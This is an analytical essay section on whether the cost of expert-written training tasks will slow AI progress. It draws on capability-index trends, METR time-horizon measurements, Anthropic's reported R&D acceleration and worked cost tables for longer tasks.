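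The best reason to expect expert hours to keep falling steadily is that developers now train models to write tasks. If each DeepSeek model writes better tasks than the last, people should have fewer to check and repair. But DeepSeek hasn't published how many of each model's tasks fail inspection, and the evidence doesn't show graders improving steadily as models become more capable. For now, it seems more likely that hours will fall in large steps, field by field, as people find ways to check the work automatically.

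To settle how much expert labor models save, developers would need to measure the expert hours behind each point of improvement on a test that experts wrote and the developer kept out of training. Those hours should include writing, checking, repairing and blind solving, plus a share of the time spent on the environment. Counting tasks isn't enough, because if a model helps an expert produce ten times as many tasks in the same time but each task yields a fifth as much improvement, the expert hours per point only halve.

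A laboratory would need to repeat the measurement in the same field with at least three successive models to see whether the hours level off or keep falling. Laboratories that pay contractors by the hour already have much of the data for this, but none seems to have published it.

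## What follows for growth rates, the cost of frontier models and forecasts

AI progress has held steady or sped up since 2024 by the main published measures, even as laboratories bought more and more expert work. If the cost of experts were already slowing AI, progress should have slowed over that period. But laboratories also spent much more on chips and staff, which could have sustained the pace even if further gains had stopped getting cheaper.

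### How a growing budget hides a slowing cost curve

In the worked example with a fixed recipe, the cost of a given amount of training stops falling around year eight. A developer that doubles its budget every year might hardly notice. In the first year it can buy 2.6 times as much training as before. Suppose this raises its best model's score on a capability index by 14 points, and that the score rises with the logarithm of the amount of training. A *g*-fold increase in training over a year then adds 14 × ln *g* / ln 2.6 points.

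| Year | Cost of the training that $100 bought at the start | Points gained if the budget doubles every year | Points gained if the budget stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77 | 14.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | $51 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | $39 | 11.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | $35 | 9.9 | 0 |

Cheaper training accounts for only about a quarter of the first year's gain, and the bigger budget for the rest. By year three, labor's share of the cost has more than doubled, but the index's yearly growth has fallen by only one point, which is too little to detect in real data. The slowdown becomes obvious only when the budget stops growing.

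Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016.

### Whether measured progress slowed

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Using data through 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Its September 2026 estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. None of this looks like a slowdown, although the worked example suggests that a slowdown of a point or so would be easy to miss.

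METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which is to time skilled people on software and research tasks and then find the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. By then, the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with more tasks, and published a new suite with much longer tasks in November. The newest figure is secondhand, from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information's report that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

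| Period | Doubling time | Growth in task length per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| As reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The index and the horizons are fairly consistent with each other. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that the horizon at an 80 percent success rate doubles with every five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, or grow sevenfold a year.

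The yearly growth figures are less certain than they look in the table. When METR changed its mix of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 went from 109 days to 89, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models are now on the harder part of the scale, so if their horizons still double at the old rate, they are probably improving faster than before.

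METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain, because METR averaged only the successful attempts and used a rule of thumb for tasks nobody had solved. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, but this remains untested.

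Naam mainly objects that these measures cover tidy tasks with automatic scoring. He compares them with OpenAI and Google figures on how well AI agents do the companies' own research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the agents managed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on ECI were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. But the agents are improving even on this messier work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without help rose from 13 percent in March 2026 to 35 percent in October.

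### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence that experts were not yet holding progress back comes from a single company. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, as summarized in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. It saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, though with little confidence.

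Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the redactions include the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, which is the closest thing to a direct measurement of what expert work contributes. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster.

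People also disagree about what caused the speed-up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's view that a hiring spree or a new supply of data may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for experiments. In his formula, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labor alone speeds progress up by 46 percent, and doubling both labor and compute doubles it. Once he counts the extra chips separately, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

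Tadepalli's formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which rules out in advance the labor limit the pessimists fear, so it can't be used to test their view. The speed-up is more direct evidence against them, because a laboratory can't nearly double its rate of progress while short of an essential input. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where a laboratory needs the fewest experts, so an expert shortage in medicine or law might not affect it at all.

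### Who pays for a new capability

Old AI capabilities are getting cheaper while new ones are getting more expensive. The data series that show falling prices track old capabilities. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which is close to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. If the first AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000, then at the faster rate the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Windows on Theory's blog essay *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* likewise says that reaching a level is much cheaper and easier the second time than the first.

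These prices are for running a model and leave out what the first developer spent to reach that level, including the tasks it commissioned and the experiments that failed. The series from Cottier and colleagues describes the first developer's costs, which rise by a factor of 2.4 a year.

A follower avoids most of the expert bill by training on the leader's answers or buying the same tasks from a vendor at the shared price. In an invented example, a leader spends $1 billion on compute and $200 million on expert tasks. A year later, a follower reaches the same level by copying the leader's answers and spending $200 million on compute and $10 million on its own tasks. Experts make up 17 percent of the leader's bill and 5 percent of the follower's. Developers behind the frontier also tend to publish more about their training, so published recipes probably make expert labor look less important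 than it is at the frontier.

A follower can save only so much. Epoch AI suspects that below some size a model can't have strong general abilities, however well it imitates a larger one. Models trained heavily on another model's answers also seem more brittle, and benchmarks tend to overstate their abilities. A follower that wants a reliable product may have to pay experts to fix these weaknesses.

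The price of an existing AI capability falls partly because developers spend more on training frontier models. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. GPT-5.2 was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, so part of the user's saving came from OpenAI's additional spending on training.

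The leading laboratory also has little time to earn its money back. If the price of a capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it drops by 33 to 44 percent in the first three months. If the cost of expert labor for each new level keeps rising while prices fall this fast, a laboratory could decide that the next level isn't worth paying for, even if it could find all the experts it needed.

### What forecasts assume about experts

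Cottier and colleagues also extrapolated the growth in hardware and energy costs and predicted that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. That projection leaves out salaried research staff, who accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost of the four models they broke down. Hardware accounted for 47 to 67 percent and energy for the rest. The breakdown omits data bought from outside experts, which was reasonable for models like GPT-3 but isn't for models trained on commissioned tasks.

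If spending on experts stays at a tenth of spending on compute, a cost forecast that leaves out experts will be about 9 percent too low every year, but its growth rate will be correct. The error becomes serious only if expert costs grow faster than compute costs.

Forecasters who extend a trend in capability assume that developers' purchases of everything that produced it, including labor, will keep growing as before. The *Windows on Theory* essay points out that METR's chart puts time on the horizontal axis, but compute, staff, data and investment all grew over that time. Expert hours grew too.

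The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies heavily on METR's measurements. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI could complete tasks that take people months by late 2026 and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027, on a METR-style scale. In November 2026, METR measured about a work week. The group has revised its forecasts since publishing the scenario, and in April 2026 it estimated that task length had recently been doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

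The blogger Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's finding about research speed at Anthropic came several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario's timeline. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't contribute to its report, says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation leaves out possible shortages of inputs, including expert labor.

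### What longer tasks would cost

If models need practice on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that limit doubles every four months, the tasks get eight times longer every year. Suppose a laboratory wants 1,000 tasks and pays an expert $150 an hour to solve each one once, to check that it is possible and that the grader accepts a correct answer.

| | Hours per task | Cost of 1,000 tasks | Time for one person to finish one task |
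|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 16 | $2.4 million | Two days |
| Year 1 | 128 | $19 million | Three weeks |
| Year 2 | 1,024 | $154 million | Six months |
| Year 3 | 8,192 | $1.2 billion | About four years |

Starting from a 40-hour work week instead of 16 hours would make every figure 2.5 times larger. The leading laboratories could afford the third year's bill, but not easily. The $8 billion that OpenAI reportedly plans to spend on experts and environments in 2030 would buy about 6,500 such tasks if it were spent on nothing else.

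Suppose a developer spends $100 million on compute and $10 million on experts. Compute spending grows 2.4-fold a year, and expert spending grows eightfold, in line with task length. After two years, the developer spends $576 million on compute and $640 million on experts, so a forecast based on compute alone would miss more than half of the total.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. A laboratory could hire a different person for each of the 1,000 tasks and would still wait four years for the first one. Models' horizon nearly triples in the six months it takes to solve a second-year task. It grows about 5,000-fold in the four years it takes to solve a third-year task, so that task would be far too easy by the time it was ready. Laboratories will therefore have to make tasks differently unless the trend slows.

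One change is to split the work. AI Productivity reports Cotra's view that a month-long software project usually consists of dozens of smaller tasks that can run in parallel. If a third-year task divides into 32 equal pieces, 32 experts can finish it in about six and a half weeks. The cost is still $1.2 billion for 1,000 tasks, plus the cost of fitting the pieces together. If half the work must be done in order, the task still takes about two years.

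The larger saving comes if a model can learn long tasks by practicing only the pieces. A laboratory would then keep buying tasks that take a few days or weeks, and the eightfold yearly growth in cost would stop. Surge AI's experiments give some reason for hope, because training taught models working habits that helped on unfamiliar tests. But a model trained only on pieces gets no practice in deciding how to divide up a year of work.

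Laboratories can also write tasks without solving them, in which case longer tasks need more expert time only if they take longer to write. An instruction to make a large program run twice as fast may take a few hours to write but months for a skilled team to carry out. The table compares three approaches, assuming an expert needs 20 hours to write each task and its grader.

| Approach, for 1,000 tasks | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
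|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and solve every task | $5.4 million | $22 million | $157 million | $1.2 billion |
| Write every task, solve one in 20 | $3.1 million | $4 million | $11 million | $64 million |
| Write every task, solve none | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |

A laboratory can remove most of the cost by having only a sample of the tasks solved, but the cost starts growing again once solving the sample costs more than writing the tasks. If no tasks are solved, the cost stays flat, but the laboratory has to trust that each task is possible and that its grader works. That is much riskier for a corporate merger plan than for a speed measurement.

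METR has had this problem with its own tasks. In January 2026, its suite contained 31 tasks that it estimated would take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only 5 of them. The previous version had 14 such tasks, 6 with measured times.

Money alone doesn't seem to explain this. At $150 an hour, one eight-hour attempt at each of the other 26 tasks would cost about $31,000. The true cost would be higher because some tasks take much longer than eight hours and some attempts would fail, but a nonprofit could probably still afford it. It may be harder to find and supervise people with the right skills and several free days. A laboratory training a model doesn't need to know exactly how long a task takes a person, so it can skip some of this work, but it still needs a valid grader. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder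 to measure" in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. An evaluation and an RL task both need a clear problem and a sound grader, so this result is evidence against the view that models will soon write their own training data. The evidence is limited because METR wanted a few good designs, while a laboratory can learn something from thousands of mediocre tasks.

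### What the three views predict for 2027 to 2029

The three views imply different outcomes over the next three years. The figures below start with expert labor at about 10 percent of combined spending on experts and compute, as in OpenAI's reported plans for 2025, and use the price changes from the worked example.

| | Experts slow progress | Experts stay affordable | Models write their own data |
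|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' share of spending by 2029 | About 27 percent, and rising | Still roughly 5 to 20 percent | Falling every year |
| Expert hours per gain in capability | Flat or rising | Rising slowly, along with compute | Down by more than a third every year |
| Capability index while budgets grow | Drifts below 14 points a year | Stays near 14 to 15 points a year | Holds steady or speeds up |
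| Capability index if budgets level off | Almost stops | Slows to what cheaper compute supplies | Keeps rising |
| Fields without automatic checks | Fall further behind | Improve as laboratories buy tasks | Begin to catch up |

Expert labor becomes 50 percent more expensive relative to compute every year, so experts' share of the cost falls only if the expert hours per gain shrink by more than a third a year. By 2029, a gain would have to take less than 30 percent of the expert hours it takes in 2026. If models cut the hours by 20 percent a year, laboratories would save a great deal of money, but experts' share would still rise. The required reduction is smaller if each gain also needs more chip operations than the last.

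Even if experts stay affordable, their total pay grows quickly. If OpenAI's spending on experts and environments grows at a steady rate to the planned $8 billion in 2030, it would be about $2.3 billion in 2027 and $5.3 billion in 2029. Spending well above that path, without matching growth in compute, would support the pessimists. Spending that levels off while models keep improving in law and medicine would support the view that models are taking over the experts' work.

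Time horizons will be less helpful for forecasting as they grow. If the time horizon is one work week in late 2026, doubling every four months would bring it to about ten working years by late 2029, and doubling every seven months to about eight months. METR would need people to validate tasks of that length to tell which had happened. According to AI Productivity's summary, Cotra expects the concept of a time horizon to start breaking down at around 100 hours.

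Some predictions can be checked sooner. Cotra's naive extrapolation ends in November 2027, as does the 12-month period in which METR tentatively expects no major obstacle. If Anthropic's progress has slowed by then while its budget kept growing, a shortage of good tasks would be one of the first explanations to check.

A pause in spending would be the clearest test of the three views, because they differ most on what would happen next. In the worked example, a developer gains less than 2 points in year five if its budget stays flat, compared with almost 12 if its budget keeps doubling. If a leading laboratory held its budget flat for a year or two and its models still improved at close to the old rate, the pessimists would struggle to explain it.
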